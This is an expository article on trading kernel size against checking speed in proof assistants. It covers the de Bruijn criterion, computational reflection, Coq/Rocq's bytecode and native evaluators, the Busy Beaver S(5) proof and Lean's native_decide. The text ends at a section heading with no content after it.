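# Trading kernel size for checking speed in very large proofs

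## What does a proof kernel check, and why does its size compete with its speed?

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it. The user supplies definitions, theorems and proofs, and the program checks that every proof step follows the rules of a fixed logic. Mathematicians have used proof assistants on proofs too long or too computational for human referees, and engineers use them to prove that software meets its specification. Well-known examples are Rocq (formerly Coq), Lean, Isabelle and HOL Light.

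Besides the logic, proof assistants contain parsers, libraries and *tactics*, which are procedures that search for proofs or fill in tedious steps. Programs this large have bugs, so designers allow only one component, the *kernel*, to accept theorems. A faulty tactic can waste the user's time, but it cannot produce a false theorem, because the kernel still has to check its output. However, some proofs contain enormous calculations, and a kernel small enough to read is usually slow at calculating.

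### What the kernel settles and what it leaves to trust

A kernel checks only whether a statement follows from given axioms and definitions by given rules. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, notes that such a proof concerns derivability in a formal system, not truth.

The kernel is itself a program, so we need a reason to trust it. The usual one goes back to the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system of 1968 pioneered machine checking. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, by Barendregt and Wiedijk, explains his reasoning. Checking a formal proof only means confirming that each step follows one of a small number of rules, so the checking program can be short even when the proof takes up several megabytes. A mathematician can read such a program, and anyone who still doubts the result can check the proof with their own program. The *de Bruijn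 criterion* requires that the proofs can be checked by a program small enough to inspect or rewrite independently. The Rocq manual uses the term more loosely, to mean keeping a small trusted core inside a much more complex system. This is a weaker requirement, because a system can meet it without giving its proofs to an independent checker.

*Trusted code*, also called the trusted computing base, means every program whose fault could let a false theorem through. It always includes more than the kernel. In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier says his Coq proof depends on the processor, the operating system, the Coq checker, and the compiler that translated Coq from the programming language OCaml into machine code. He defends relying on these because they are all off-the-shelf products that other people test on other jobs. This argument rests on wide use rather than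 small size, and it would not cover code added to a kernel for one big proof.

Readers also have to trust the theorem's statement, because no checker can tell whether a formal sentence means what its author intended. To be sure that Gonthier's final theorem is the Four Color Theorem, a reader has to review about 200 lines of definitions, covering real numbers and maps, but not the other 60,000 or so lines. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, thinks the danger of a wrong statement is smaller in pure mathematics, where the definitions already exist, but serious in computer security, where he complains of models biased towards the result their authors wanted. Appel, Michael and colleagues, in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, check proofs that a piece of machine code is safe to run. Their trusted base consists of the logic, the checker and the definition of "safe",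 which is part of the statement.

Using a second checker somewhat shortens the list of things the user must trust. Lean's reference manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks. The strictest is for proofs that may be malicious, which the manual takes to include AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. In this check, a tool called comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, and can replay it through both Lean's own kernel and nanoda, a checker that independent developers wrote in Rust. A bug then does harm only if it affects both checkers. The user must still trust the soundness of Lean's logic, the sandbox, comparator and a human reading of the statement.

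### Two ways to build a kernel

The HOL family of provers, which includes HOL Light and Isabelle, descends from Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF. In that system's predecessor, complete proofs easily filled the memory of a machine that could address little more than one megabyte. According to Paulson, Milner's idea was to keep the theorems and throw away the proofs. The kernel defines a data type of theorems, with the axioms as its starting values and the inference rules as its only operations. For example, a rule might take the theorems *a = b* and *b = c* and return *a = c*. The programming language's type checker prevents any other code from creating a value of this type, so any theorem in memory must have been derived from the axioms by the rules.

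The LCF architecture leaves nothing for an outsider to recheck, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel that ran. For this reason, Paulson calls the architecture an alternative to the de Bruijn criterion rather than an implementation of it.

Coq and Lean are based on type theory. Their tactics build a *proof term*, a stored data structure that records the complete proof. In these logics a statement is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so the kernel is a type checker. It confirms that the term's type is the statement being proved. A different checker can check the same term later, as de Bruijn wanted.

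Unlike the HOL kernels, a kernel based on type checking can accept two expressions as equal because they compute to the same result. Suppose a term proves some property of 2 × 3, but the theorem is stated for 6. The kernel computes both sides and compares the results. This is *definitional equality*, and it adds no steps to the proof term. A proof of 2 × 3 = 6 only needs to state that both sides are the same, and the same statement is enough for much larger numbers. Gonthier relied on this to keep his proof term to a reasonable size. The term records only logical steps, although checking it takes a large amount of computation.

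Barendregt and Wiedijk use the name Poincaré Principle for the rule that a certain class of equations needs no proof, provided that an algorithm can check them. Provers differ in how large this class is. In *Efficient proofs* (2002), Barendregt listed no such equations for Mizar and the HOL systems. Coq accepts without proof any equation that follows from applying functions to arguments, unfolding definitions and running recursions. For ACL2 and PVS, his entry is "Cas", short for computer algebra systems.

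Barendregt and Wiedijk admit that letting a kernel compute strains the de Bruijn criterion, which calls for a small checker, but they justify it on the ground that the basic steps of a universal model of computation are simple. Andrej Bauer, on his blog Mathematics and Computation (2016), thinks it is a design mistake to spell out a calculation as a long series of equations linked by transitivity, as an LCF kernel has to do. Barendregt and Wiedijk's justification seems sound for a kernel that carries out the simple steps one by one, but it is much weaker for a kernel that reaches the same answers by a faster and more intricate route.

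Neither design guarantees soundness by itself. The university course text *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* notes that one wrong inference rule breaks an LCF kernel, one error in the checker breaks a proof-term kernel, and inconsistent axioms break both.

### One multiplication, counted three ways

Take 13,338 × 3,145,727 = 41,957,706,726, a product that Barendregt and Wiedijk use as an example. In the logical definition of the natural numbers there is a zero and a successor operation S, so that 2 is S(S(0)). Four equations from Barendregt's slides define addition and multiplication:

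- 0 + x = x
- S(n) + x = S(n + x)
- 0 × x = 0
- S(n) × x = (n × x) + x

Count each use of an equation as one step. For 2 × 3, three steps unfold the multiplication into (0 + 3) + 3. One more turns 0 + 3 into 3, and another four work out 3 + 3, because addition peels the successors off its left-hand number one at a time. That makes eight. In general m × n takes

2m + 1 + n·m(m − 1)/2

steps, since each new addition has to peel a left-hand number that has grown by n since the last one. For the product above this comes to about 2.8 × 10¹⁴. If a kernel applied ten million equations a second (an invented round figure) it would need nearly eleven months. Swapping the two terms on the right of the last equation brings the count down to about 4.2 × 10¹⁰, a little over an hour, but the answer is still a string of almost 42 billion successor symbols that the kernel has to hold in memory. In return,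 a reader who trusts the four equations and the code that applies them need trust nothing further about multiplication.

In binary, 13,338 has 14 digits, and the schoolbook method (double, and add whenever the digit is 1) needs five additions of numbers with at most 36 digits. At one step per digit, the whole product takes fewer than 200 steps, while unary multiplication takes about a trillion times as many. The speedup requires no new kernel code and no additional trust, because binary numerals are ordinary definitions inside the logic, and the user proves once, through the kernel, that binary multiplication agrees with unary multiplication. Barendregt and Wiedijk treat that proof as a precondition of any substantial calculation.

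A processor does the same multiplication in one instruction, since the product fits easily into 64 bits. To use that instruction, the kernel must translate its numerals into machine words and back, and catch results too big for a word. Readers have to trust this extra code. They already had to trust the processor, but now they must also assume, without a proof in the logic, that its multiply instruction computes the same function as the × of the four equations. Barendregt and Wiedijk chose their numbers with a similar hardware failure in mind, the Pentium bug of 1994, which was an error in how an Intel chip divided. Thomas Nicely, the mathematician who ran into the bug, took several months to work out that the chip was at fault and not his own algorithms.

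Nobody would take that risk to save 200 steps on a single product. But a proof with a billion multiplications would need 200 billion steps, which take five and a half hours at the same invented rate, compared with about a second in hardware. For such a proof, size and speed do compete. A minimal kernel is short because it performs only small steps. Once better definitions can't speed up a calculation any further, the remaining way to make it much faster is to replace long runs of small steps with single large operations. Each of these operations adds code that must be trusted, whether it does machine arithmetic or compiles whole programs.

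A kernel can sometimes gain speed and still stay small. Färber (2021) rewrote a subset of the kernel of Dedukti, another proof checker, so that it could check proofs concurrently. The new kernel was small and ran faster than Dedukti on all five of his datasets. But concurrency at best divides the waiting time by the number of processors, and it cannot speed up a calculation in which every step needs the result of the previous one.

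### Three attitudes to computation

The kernel does not have to do the calculating itself. Henk Barendregt and Erik Barendsen distinguished three attitudes to computation in proofs, which they called accepting, skeptical and autarkic. *Dependently Typed Programming based on Automated Theorem Proving* (2011) restates all three under the same names.

In the accepting approach, the prover uses the external program as an *oracle*, taking its answers as true without evidence. This takes little work to set up and runs as fast as the program itself, but the whole program becomes part of the trusted code. *A Survey of Languages for Formalizing Mathematics* (2020) cites the decision procedures of PVS and Mizar's use of SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a Boolean formula has a solution. Bugs are not the only risk with computer algebra systems. According to *An Extensible Ad Hoc Interface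 between Lean and Mathematica* (2017), these systems may treat small terms at the end of a series as zero, or fall back on numerical approximation, without warning the user. Such shortcuts can be reasonable in algebra software, but they invalidate a proof.

Under the skeptical attitude, the external program must deliver its answer with a *certificate*, data that lets a simpler program confirm the answer. Suppose the claim is that 41,957,706,726 has a divisor between 13,000 and 14,000. Finding one may take a search, but the certificate is the pair 13,338 and 3,145,727, which can be checked with one multiplication. The searching program can be obscure and buggy because its answer is checked separately. Barendregt's slides describe a larger case, in which Oostdijk, Caprotti and Elbers combined Coq with the computer algebra system GAP to prove a 40-digit number prime.

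Short certificates do not always exist. Sometimes a program can produce only a trace of its run, with a logical justification for each step. According to Barendregt and Wiedijk, the length of such a proof is on the order of the length of the computation. The multiplication is one such case, because no obvious hint would make the product much easier to confirm than to compute.

An autarkic, or self-sufficient, computation happens inside the prover. A user writes the program in the logic, proves it correct and runs it there, as with binary multiplication above. The general technique is called computational reflection. *Dependently Typed Programming based on Automated Theorem Proving* calls the autarkic approach the ideal, because an internally verified solver is guaranteed to give correct output, and gives the example of Coq's `ring` tactic, which proves algebraic identities. But somebody has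 to build an efficient version of the solver again inside the proof system. The solver also runs only as fast as the prover can run programs written in its own logic, and a minimal kernel runs them slowly.

Beeson's *Mixing Computations and Proofs* divides the field in nearly the same way, into verifying the algorithm, verifying the results of an unverified algorithm, and trusting an external computation. Real systems combine these approaches. For example, a prover that compiles a verified program to machine code and trusts the output takes the autarkic approach to the program and the accepting approach to the compiler.

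The user can also end up with either a *theorem* or a *verdict*. A theorem is a statement that the kernel has accepted, and later proofs can build on it. A verdict is an external checker's yes or no. A verdict from a short, carefully written checker may deserve more confidence than a theorem from a badly written kernel, but no proof inside the prover can use it directly. The user can assert it as an axiom, which adds the external checker to the trusted code. Or the user can prove inside the logic that the checker answers yes only when the statement holds, but the kernel must still establish that the checker answered yes on this particular input.

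## How does computational reflection replace a long proof with a computation?

In computational reflection, the user writes a checker that returns only true or false, and proves once that a statement holds whenever the checker returns true for it. To verify a new statement, the kernel runs the checker and confirms that the result is true. Each new statement then needs one run of the checker and very little proof, whereas a program that generates proofs has to write a new one every time.

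The method has four steps:

1. Choose a type of data that can represent the statements of interest, and write P(x) for the statement that the value x represents.
2. Write a function *check* in the logic's own programming language. It takes x and returns true or false.
3. Prove the *soundness theorem*: for every x, check(x) = true implies P(x).
4. To prove P(a) for a particular a, apply the theorem to a, together with a proof that check(a) = true.

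The proof that step 4 asks for is trivial to write down. If the soundness theorem is called `sound`, the complete proof term for P(a) is

`sound a (refl true)`

where `refl true` is the one-step proof that true = true. The theorem calls for a proof of check(a) = true, and the user supplies a proof of true = true. These match only if check(a) and true are definitionally equal, so the kernel evaluates check(a). If the result is true, it accepts the term, and if the result is false, it rejects it. The evaluation does the work of the old proof, and the term keeps no record of it.

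The function *check* stays outside the trusted code because the user could not prove its soundness theorem if it ever returned true for a false statement. Soundness does not guarantee that *check* recognises every true statement, since a function that always returns false is also sound. A user who wants that guarantee needs a separate completeness theorem.

### Proving that 1000 is even

*Library Cpdt.Reflection*, a chapter from a textbook on Coq, defines evenness by two rules: 0 is even, and if n is even then so is n + 2. To prove directly that 1000 is even, start with the first rule and apply the second 500 times. That is only 501 steps, but each use of the second rule also has to name the number n that it applies to, and in unary the number n takes n + 1 symbols. The 500 uses name the numbers 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 998, which together take 1 + 3 + 5 + … + 999 = 250,000 symbols. For an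 even number n, the whole proof term has

(n/2)² + n/2 + 1

symbols, so doubling n makes the term about four times as long.

For the reflective proof, the checking function is

- even(0) = true
- even(1) = false
- even(n + 2) = even(n)

and the soundness theorem states that even(n) = true implies that n is even. The proof is an induction in steps of two. For 0, use the first rule. For 1, the assumption would be false = true, which is impossible. For n + 2, the assumption even(n + 2) = true computes to even(n) = true, so n is even by the induction hypothesis, and the second rule then makes n + 2 even.

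The proof for 1000 is now `sound 1000 (refl true)`, which consists of a numeral of 1,001 symbols and a few other symbols. To check it, the kernel applies the third equation 500 times, reaches even(0) and gets true. For 1001, it would reach even(1), get false and reject the term. The textbook's own checker also returns a proof when the answer is yes, but its proof term still grows only in proportion to n.

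Most of those 1,001 symbols are there because the numeral is unary. With binary numerals, 1000 is 1111101000, and *check* needs to read only the last digit. The soundness theorem then states that a numeral ending in 0 stands for an even number, and the kernel needs about one step. The user can choose any algorithm they can prove sound, even one that looks nothing like the definition of evenness.

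### Ring identities

Most statements, unlike numbers, are not data that a function in Coq's logic can inspect. Such a function cannot tell whether a proposition is an "and" or an "or", or find the product in (x + 1)(x − 1). The user therefore defines a data type of expression trees and an *interpretation function* that turns each tree back into the expression it represents. A tactic outside the logic has to do the reverse, called *reification*, which turns the goal into a tree. This tactic need not be trusted, because the kernel interprets the tree and compares the result with the goal. If the tree is wrong, the kernel rejects the proof.

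Boutin (1997), in *Using reflection to build efficient and certified decision procedures*, applied the method in Coq to ring identities, which are equations that follow from the ordinary laws of addition and multiplication. A version for one variable shows how this works. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, represents a polynomial by the list of its coefficients, with the interpretation

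- poly([ ], x) = 0
- poly(h :: t, x) = h + x · poly(t, x)

where h :: t is the list that starts with h and continues with t. The list [−1, 0, 1], for example, stands for x² − 1. A function *norm* can convert any expression tree into such a list. It turns a constant c into [c] and the variable into [0, 1], adds lists entry by entry, multiplies them the way one multiplies polynomials at school, and deletes any zeros at the end.

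Both sides of the identity (x + 1)(x − 1) = x·x − 1 normalize to the list [−1, 0, 1]. The left side is [1, 1] times [−1, 1]. The right side is [0, 1] times [0, 1], which is [0, 0, 1], plus [−1]. By the soundness theorem, the value of e at x equals poly(norm(e), x) for every tree e and every x, so two trees with the same list agree at every x. The user proves this theorem by induction on trees, and that one proof contains all the uses of distributivity and the other ring laws.

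Deleting the zeros matters only for completeness. Without this step, *norm* would turn x − x into [0, 0] and 0 into [0], so *check* would return false for a true identity, but it would still never return true for a false one.

A larger example is (x + 1)¹⁰⁰ = (x² + 2x + 1)⁵⁰, with powers as another kind of tree node. Multiplying out the left side one factor at a time takes 4,950 additions of coefficients, and the result has 101 coefficients, the largest with 30 digits. A proof by rewriting has to justify each of these additions and every regrouping of like terms. The reflective proof term contains two small trees and a reference to the soundness theorem.

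The variable x can also stand for a subexpression the procedure has no rules for, such as sin t. *Library Cpdt.Reflection* includes a catch-all case for such subexpressions in its normaliser for monoids, which are structures with a single associative operation and a neutral element. Some procedures must detect when the same unknown subexpression occurs twice. A function in the logic cannot compare arbitrary terms, so the reifying tactic gives each distinct subexpression an index, and the function compares the indices. Coq's `ring` and `field` tactics extend the same approach.

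### Metafunctions and the Poincaré Principle

Robert Boyer and J Moore had used a similar method almost twenty years before Boutin, in an automatic prover whose logic resembles the programming language Lisp. Boyer and Moore (1979), in *Metafunctions*, a report that came out as a book chapter in 1981, start from a practical failure. Their prover could use the cancellation law to turn x + y = x + z into y = z, but only if the common term came first on both sides. It could do nothing with

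(A + I) + (B + K) = J + (K + (I + X))

and they could not state a lemma that covered common terms at every depth. They could have changed the prover's code, but a mistake there might have made the prover unsound.

Their solution was to let the user write the new simplification as a function in the prover's own logic, which they call a *metafunction*. It works on data that represent terms. A second function, MEANING, gives the value of the represented term once its variables have values. Before the prover will use a metafunction fn, it has to prove that

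MEANING(x, a) = MEANING(fn(x), a)

for every x that represents a term and every assignment a of values to variables, and that fn(x) also represents a term. MEANING has the same role as the interpretation function in Coq.

Boyer and Moore's cancellation function took about 100 lines, and one of them got the prover to prove it correct in less than a day. The first attempt failed because the function cancelled several copies of a term on one side against a single copy on the other, so it would have turned A + A + B = A + C into B = C. Someone who wrote the same code directly into the prover would not have been forced to find this bug. However, Boyer and Moore suspected that the correctness proof could take weeks with a simple proof checker instead of their automatic prover.

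Once the Boyer-Moore prover has the correctness proof, it compiles the metafunction and runs it inside its simplifier at the speed of hand-written code. In Coq, by contrast, the kernel evaluates the function by the rules of the logic. Users of the Boyer-Moore prover must trust that the compiled Lisp code agrees with the logical definition. Harrison points out that integers in this Lisp dialect silently wrapped around when they grew too large, so Boyer and Moore wrote their own addition function, which fails instead. He considers their approach careful but informal.

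In Coq, the Poincaré Principle allows the evaluation to take place without proof steps. The principle is named after Henri Poincaré, who wrote in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) that we verify 2 + 2 = 4 rather than prove it. Without the principle, check(a) = true would need its own step-by-step proof, which for the number 1000 would again take about 500 steps.

How much this matters depends on whether the prover stores its proofs. Barendregt and Wiedijk call a proof *ephemeral* if the system checks each step and then forgets it, and *petrified* if the system stores it for later use. An ephemeral record of a computation takes only time, but a petrified one may take up as much memory as the proof that reflection was supposed to replace. They observe that systems with petrified proofs have often adopted the Poincaré Principle.

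In *Computational set theory*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Wiedijk (2014) imagines adding the principle to standard set theory as a single proof rule, which would let a proof use calculations in a functional language without writing out their steps. But a prover with this rule needs an evaluator, and Wiedijk calls the Coq kernel huge, nearly the size of the entire Mizar system.

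### Reflection principles that strengthen a theory

Logicians use the word "reflection" for something quite different, and Harrison takes care to separate the two. A theory that includes basic arithmetic can talk about its own proofs by encoding formulas as numbers. A *logical reflection principle* is a new axiom, or family of axioms, expressing trust in those proofs. The best-known version states, for every sentence φ:

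if φ is provable, then φ.

The principle that φ holds whenever the theory proves φ needs its own axiom, even though it looks obvious. By a theorem of Löb from 1955, the theory can prove this statement only for those φ that it can already prove. If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, the statement amounts to saying that the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the principle therefore gives a stronger theory.

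Adding the axiom that a theory is consistent can also make a consistent theory inconsistent. Suppose we add the false axiom "S is inconsistent" to a consistent theory S. By Gödel's theorem, the resulting theory T is still consistent. But T proves that S is inconsistent, and hence that T is too, since T contains all the axioms of S. Adding the axiom "T is consistent" to T therefore produces a contradiction.

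Computational reflection does not add any axioms. The two rules already prove that 1000 is even, and the soundness theorem is an ordinary theorem that makes another proof shorter. The interpretation functions are ordinary definitions too. Harrison quotes Boyer and Moore on their function MEANING: "There is nothing magic or 'meta' about this function." Tarski showed that a theory of this kind cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, so the interpretation functions avoid the difficulties of logical reflection by covering only a fragment of the language, such as sums and products.

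*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) uses "computational reflection" differently, to mean a system's ability to inspect and modify itself, which is a common meaning in programming language research.

### Can LCF systems do without reflection?

Boyer and Moore thought that LCF's main weakness was inefficiency, since it had to "plod through proofs at the lowest level" however clever the user's procedures were. By 1995 this had become a common view, and Harrison objected that its supporters offered neither theory nor case studies. He borrowed Rob Arthan's question of whether there are natural problems that a program can decide in reasonable time, but for which there is no reasonable way to find a proof from the primitive rules. As far as Harrison knew, nobody had given a convincing example.

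Harrison also argues that LCF systems can already get much of the benefit of reflection. A user of HOL can prove one theorem about all lists of coefficients, for example that every polynomial is differentiable, and then apply it to a particular list in a few steps. The user can also define functions in the logic and run them by inference. Harrison expects this to be slower only by a constant factor, as long as the algorithm doesn't use arrays or other updatable memory and the prover can quickly check whether two terms are identical.

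The parity example supports him. An LCF kernel would start from the theorem that 0 is even, apply the second rule 500 times and keep only the latest theorem. That takes 501 inferences, and evaluating even(1000) also takes 501 steps. The proof takes up 250,000 symbols only if it is stored with every numeral written out in full. A system that stores proofs can avoid most of them by letting the numerals share memory, because each numeral is part of the next. HOL can also use the trick with the last binary digit, as an ordinary lemma.

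Harrison's example is an equation between two long sums with the same terms in a different order. A direct program compares the two collections of terms, which takes on the order of n log n comparisons at best. A HOL procedure can achieve the same growth rate using primitive inferences.

But a constant factor can still decide whether a proof is feasible. Harrison tested a hard case, binary decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent Boolean functions compactly by sharing their parts. His version in HOL ran about 40 times slower than a direct implementation in the programming language Standard ML. He thought this acceptable for an example he had picked because it was difficult. A slowdown of that size is acceptable for a computation that takes a minute, but it would stretch one that takes a week to about nine months.

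The slowdown is worse for arithmetic, and Harrison admits that it may be enormous. It was a factor of about 20,000 in the earlier example of a billion multiplications. At that rate, an hour of machine arithmetic would take over two years.

Harrison expected faster computers to reduce the problem. He recognized that they wouldn't if typical proofs grew along with computer speed, but he thought this unlikely. He may have been right about typical proofs, since in everyday work the user's thinking still takes the most time. But the problem remains for exceptional proofs. The proof of the Four Color Theorem that Barendregt and Wiedijk describe requires checking 633 configurations, involving millions of cases, and some SAT proofs now run to terabytes. For proofs this large, a factor of 40 can determine whether a proof is feasible.

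Harrison's argument is also weaker for systems that store their proofs, such as Nuprl and Coq. He grants that reflection is especially appealing in Nuprl, a prover based on type theory, where every primitive inference takes up memory as well as time. When he wrote, only one major prover had put reflection to practical use, and its users rarely used it. Boutin's paper on Coq appeared two years later.

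Reflection saves the kernel from constructing or storing a proof for each step, but it does not remove the constant factor on its own, because a plain evaluator still has to multiply digit by digit. Harrison warned that simulating a checker inside the logic might be even slower than the LCF approach. He argued that the checker is worth the trouble only if it runs as a real program, and that someone must then justify the claim that this program computes the same function as the definition in the logic.

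## How do provers run programs faster, and what does each faster evaluator add to the trusted code?

A reflective proof is only as fast as the *evaluator*, the component that runs programs written in the logic. The simplest evaluators apply the rules of the logic one at a time. Faster ones first translate the program into instructions for a virtual machine or a real processor, so the reader must also trust the translation.

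### Step-by-step reduction

Coq's original evaluator stores a program as a tree. It searches the tree for a place where a rule applies, replaces that part with the result, and repeats until no rule applies. This adds no trusted code, because a type-theory kernel needs the same rules anyway to decide definitional equality. But the evaluator spends much of its time inspecting and rebuilding the tree.

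The order of evaluation also affects speed. Grégoire and Leroy (2002), in *A Compiled Implementation of Strong Reduction*, timed Coq on the factorial of 9 in unary numerals. Coq took 61.6 seconds when it evaluated each function's arguments first, and 466 seconds when it evaluated them only on demand. When they asked only whether the factorial is even, Coq took 46.9 seconds evaluating arguments first and 4.82 seconds evaluating them on demand. Coq could use only evaluation on demand when comparing two terms.

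### How vm_compute handles unknowns

Compilers for functional programming languages already ran programs like these quickly. The Coq developers could not use one unchanged, because a kernel also has to compute with variables that have no value.

For example, a kernel should accept the functions x ↦ 1 + x and x ↦ S(x) as equal, where S is the successor operation, because the earlier equations for addition reduce 1 + x to S(0 + x) and then to S(x). An ordinary compiled program can't check this because it can't compute 1 + x before x has a value. It also can't inspect a function, which after compilation is only a block of instructions to call.

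Grégoire and Leroy gave their virtual machine a new kind of value for this purpose, the *accumulator*. It holds an unknown and any operations on it that the program could not complete. To compare the two functions above, the kernel creates a new accumulator y, calls both functions on it and compares the results. Both calls return S(y), so the functions are equal.

The function x ↦ x + 1 gives a different result. Addition recurses on its left-hand number, which is now the unknown y, so the machine returns an accumulator that records the unfinished sum y + 1. This does not match S(y), so the comparison fails. A kernel should give this answer, because x + 1 and 1 + x are not definitionally equal. They are equal for every number x, but proving it takes induction.

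When the user wants the result as a term, a procedure called *readback* converts the machine's value into one. It copies constructors such as S and turns each accumulator back into a variable with its unfinished operations. To convert a function, it calls the function on a new accumulator and reads back the result.

The machine is a small extension of the one that runs OCaml *bytecode*, the instructions for a virtual processor. An accumulator has the same layout in memory as a function, and its code is a single instruction that stores the arguments it receives. The machine can therefore call a function without first testing whether it is an accumulator, and programs without unknowns run at almost full speed.

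Coq users call this evaluator with the command `vm_compute`. In the original tests it took 14.2 seconds to compute the factorial of 9, but only 0.447 seconds to compute it and decide whether it is even. Most of the difference is readback, since the factorial is a term with 362,880 successor symbols, while the parity test returns only true or false. The checking function of a reflective proof also returns true or false, so reflection largely avoids the time spent on readback.

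Grégoire and Leroy also tested the part of the Four Color proof that checks colorings of planar graphs. On a 1 GHz Pentium III with 256 MB of memory, their evaluator was 33 to 45 times faster than the old one. The time to check one group of graphs fell from 680 seconds to 14.8. On the largest group, the old evaluator ran out of memory, while the new one finished in 69.6 seconds. Coq's standard library, which involves little computation, took 3% longer to check because compiling its terms gained almost nothing.

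In exchange, the reader has to trust a bytecode compiler, a comparison procedure and a readback procedure, all written in OCaml, and an interpreter written in C. Grégoire proved the design correct in a 5,000-line Coq development, to make sure a faulty evaluator would not make Coq inconsistent. The proof covers the compilation scheme, readback, comparison and a model of the abstract machine, but not the C code that runs. Users have since found bugs in this part of Coq that made false statements provable.

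The new evaluator also drops type annotations from terms before the kernel compares them. In 2002, nobody had shown that this was safe for a logic with inductive types such as the natural numbers. Barras and Grégoire addressed this question in a 2005 paper.

### native_compute

Grégoire and Leroy also extracted the Four Color computation as an OCaml program, which ran 3.5 to 5.6 times faster when compiled to machine code than on their bytecode machine. In *Full reduction at full throttle* (2011), Boespflug, Dénès and Grégoire brought most of this gain into Coq. Their evaluator, now called `native_compute`, translates a term into an OCaml program, compiles it with the standard OCaml compiler and runs the machine code.

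Expressing accumulators in ordinary OCaml avoids the need to maintain a modified compiler. Each accumulator is a function that adds its argument to a list and returns another function of the same kind. The program overwrites a tag in that function's memory block so that readback can tell it from a real function. Each data type also gets an extra case for accumulators. Addition, for example, becomes an OCaml function with three cases for its left-hand number: zero, a successor, or an unknown.

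Boespflug and colleagues compared the three evaluators on a 64-bit machine with 4 GB of memory:

| Task | Step by step | Bytecode | Native code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tautology check with binary decision diagrams | 4 min 53 s | 21.98 s | 11.36 s |
| Configurations in the Four Color proof | not tested | 3 h 7 min | 34 min 47 s |
| Lucas-Lehmer primality test | 10 min 10 s | 29.80 s | 8.47 s |
| 2×2×2 Rubik's cube, solvable in 11 moves | out of memory | 15.62 s | 4.48 s |
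| Cooper's quantifier elimination | not tested | 48.20 s | 9.38 s |
| 2²⁷ recursive calls that store nothing | 2 min 27 s | 14.32 s | 1.05 s |

Native code was about two to five times faster than bytecode on the five realistic tasks, and nearly fourteen times faster on an artificial test designed to keep memory management out of the measurement. Programs that allocate a lot of memory gain less because they spend much of their time in OCaml's garbage collector with either evaluator. On a 32-bit machine, where Coq's bytecode interpreter could use an extra optimization, the speedup on the Four Color configurations fell from 5.4 times to 3.1.

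Boespflug and colleagues accept that the entire OCaml compiler is now part of the trusted code, but point out that it already was, because it compiles Coq itself. This is a fair point, but Gonthier's argument for relying on the compiler, that many people test it on other jobs, is weaker here. With `native_compute`, every large proof gives the compiler a new program, and a bug that affects only this program can let a false theorem through. These programs also depend on how OCaml lays out functions in memory, which the language does not guarantee. So the reader has to trust more than before, even though the translation is the only addition to the list of trusted programs.

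### 181 million Turing machines

A recent Rocq proof shows how much computation these evaluators can handle. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The fifth Busy Beaver value, S(5), is the largest number of steps that a machine with five states and two symbols can take on a blank tape before it halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a proof that S(5) = 47,176,870. A contributor known as mxdys released the proof in 2024, building on two years of work by an online collaboration called bbchallenge.

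There are about 16.7 trillion such machines. The proof starts from a machine with no instructions and adds an instruction only when a run needs it, which leaves 181,385,789 machines to examine. It then applies a series of *deciders*, functions that return "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". Each decider has a soundness theorem for its two definite answers, so this is computational reflection.

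Stérin and The bbchallenge Collaboration (2025), in *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, list how many machines each method settled. The decider for loops settled 175,373,810, about 97%. Another decider settled 6,005,142 by building, for each machine, a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine cannot leave. Another 183 machines run for a long time before they halt, and the proof settles them by simulating up to 47,176,870 steps. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs, one of which is almost 7,000 lines long.

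Checking everything with `vm_compute`, without parallel processing, took about 13 hours on a MacBook Pro with an M3 Max. mxdys reports in *Coq-BB5*, the repository that contains the proof, that a parallel version takes about three hours with `vm_compute` and about 45 minutes with `native_compute`. The 45-minute run used 13 cores, and the three-hour run appears to have used the same number. If so, native code is about four times faster here, in line with the measurements from 2011. If step-by-step reduction were slower than `vm_compute` by the same factor as in the Four Color test, the 13-hour check would take between 18 and 24 days.

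Before this proof, the collaboration thought enumerating the machines would take too much computation for a proof assistant. At best, they expected to verify the deciders and trust a list of machines produced by an outside program. The fast evaluators add to the trusted code, but they also made it possible to include the enumeration in the theorem, so the list no longer has to be trusted.

When Rocq finishes, it prints the one axiom the proof depends on, which states that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. The output is the same whether or not Rocq used `native_compute`, because Rocq treats compiled evaluation as a way of deciding definitional equality and records no axiom for it. Readers who do not want to rely on the OCaml compiler can recheck the proof with `vm_compute`, which takes about two hours longer.

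### Lean: three versions of one tactic

Lean keeps compiled code out of its kernel. Its `decide` tactic proves statements, such as 2 + 2 ≠ 5, for which the library contains a decision procedure. The tactic looks up the procedure and evaluates it. If the result is "true", the procedure also supplies a proof.

By default, Lean evaluates the procedure twice. The *elaborator*, which turns the user's text into proof terms, evaluates it to see whether the proof will work, and the kernel evaluates it again when it checks the term. The variant `decide +kernel` skips the elaborator's evaluation. Neither variant adds trusted code, because the kernel computes the answer itself in both. Both can get stuck on functions whose recursion depends on a separate termination proof, because the evaluator must reduce that proof too.

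The third variant is `decide +native`, also called `native_decide`. It calls the Lean function `nativeEqTrue`, which takes a true-or-false expression without unknowns, compiles and runs it, and checks that the result is true. The function then adds an axiom stating that the expression equals true, which the kernel accepts without repeating the computation. Since version 4.29.0, each such computation has its own axiom.

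According to the Lean manual, native evaluation can be much more efficient than reduction, but the user must trust the compiler and every replacement that a library has attached to a definition. A library author can define a function in a way that is convenient for proofs and tell the compiler to use a faster version instead, and Lean does not require a proof that the two agree. If the fast version returns true on some input where the definition returns false, `native_decide` adds an axiom that the kernel can refute by computation, and a user can prove any statement from this contradiction. The trusted code of a native proof therefore depends on which libraries it uses. Independent checkers cannot recheck the computation because they do not have access to Lean's compiler.

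### bv_decide: a solver, a certificate and a compiled checker

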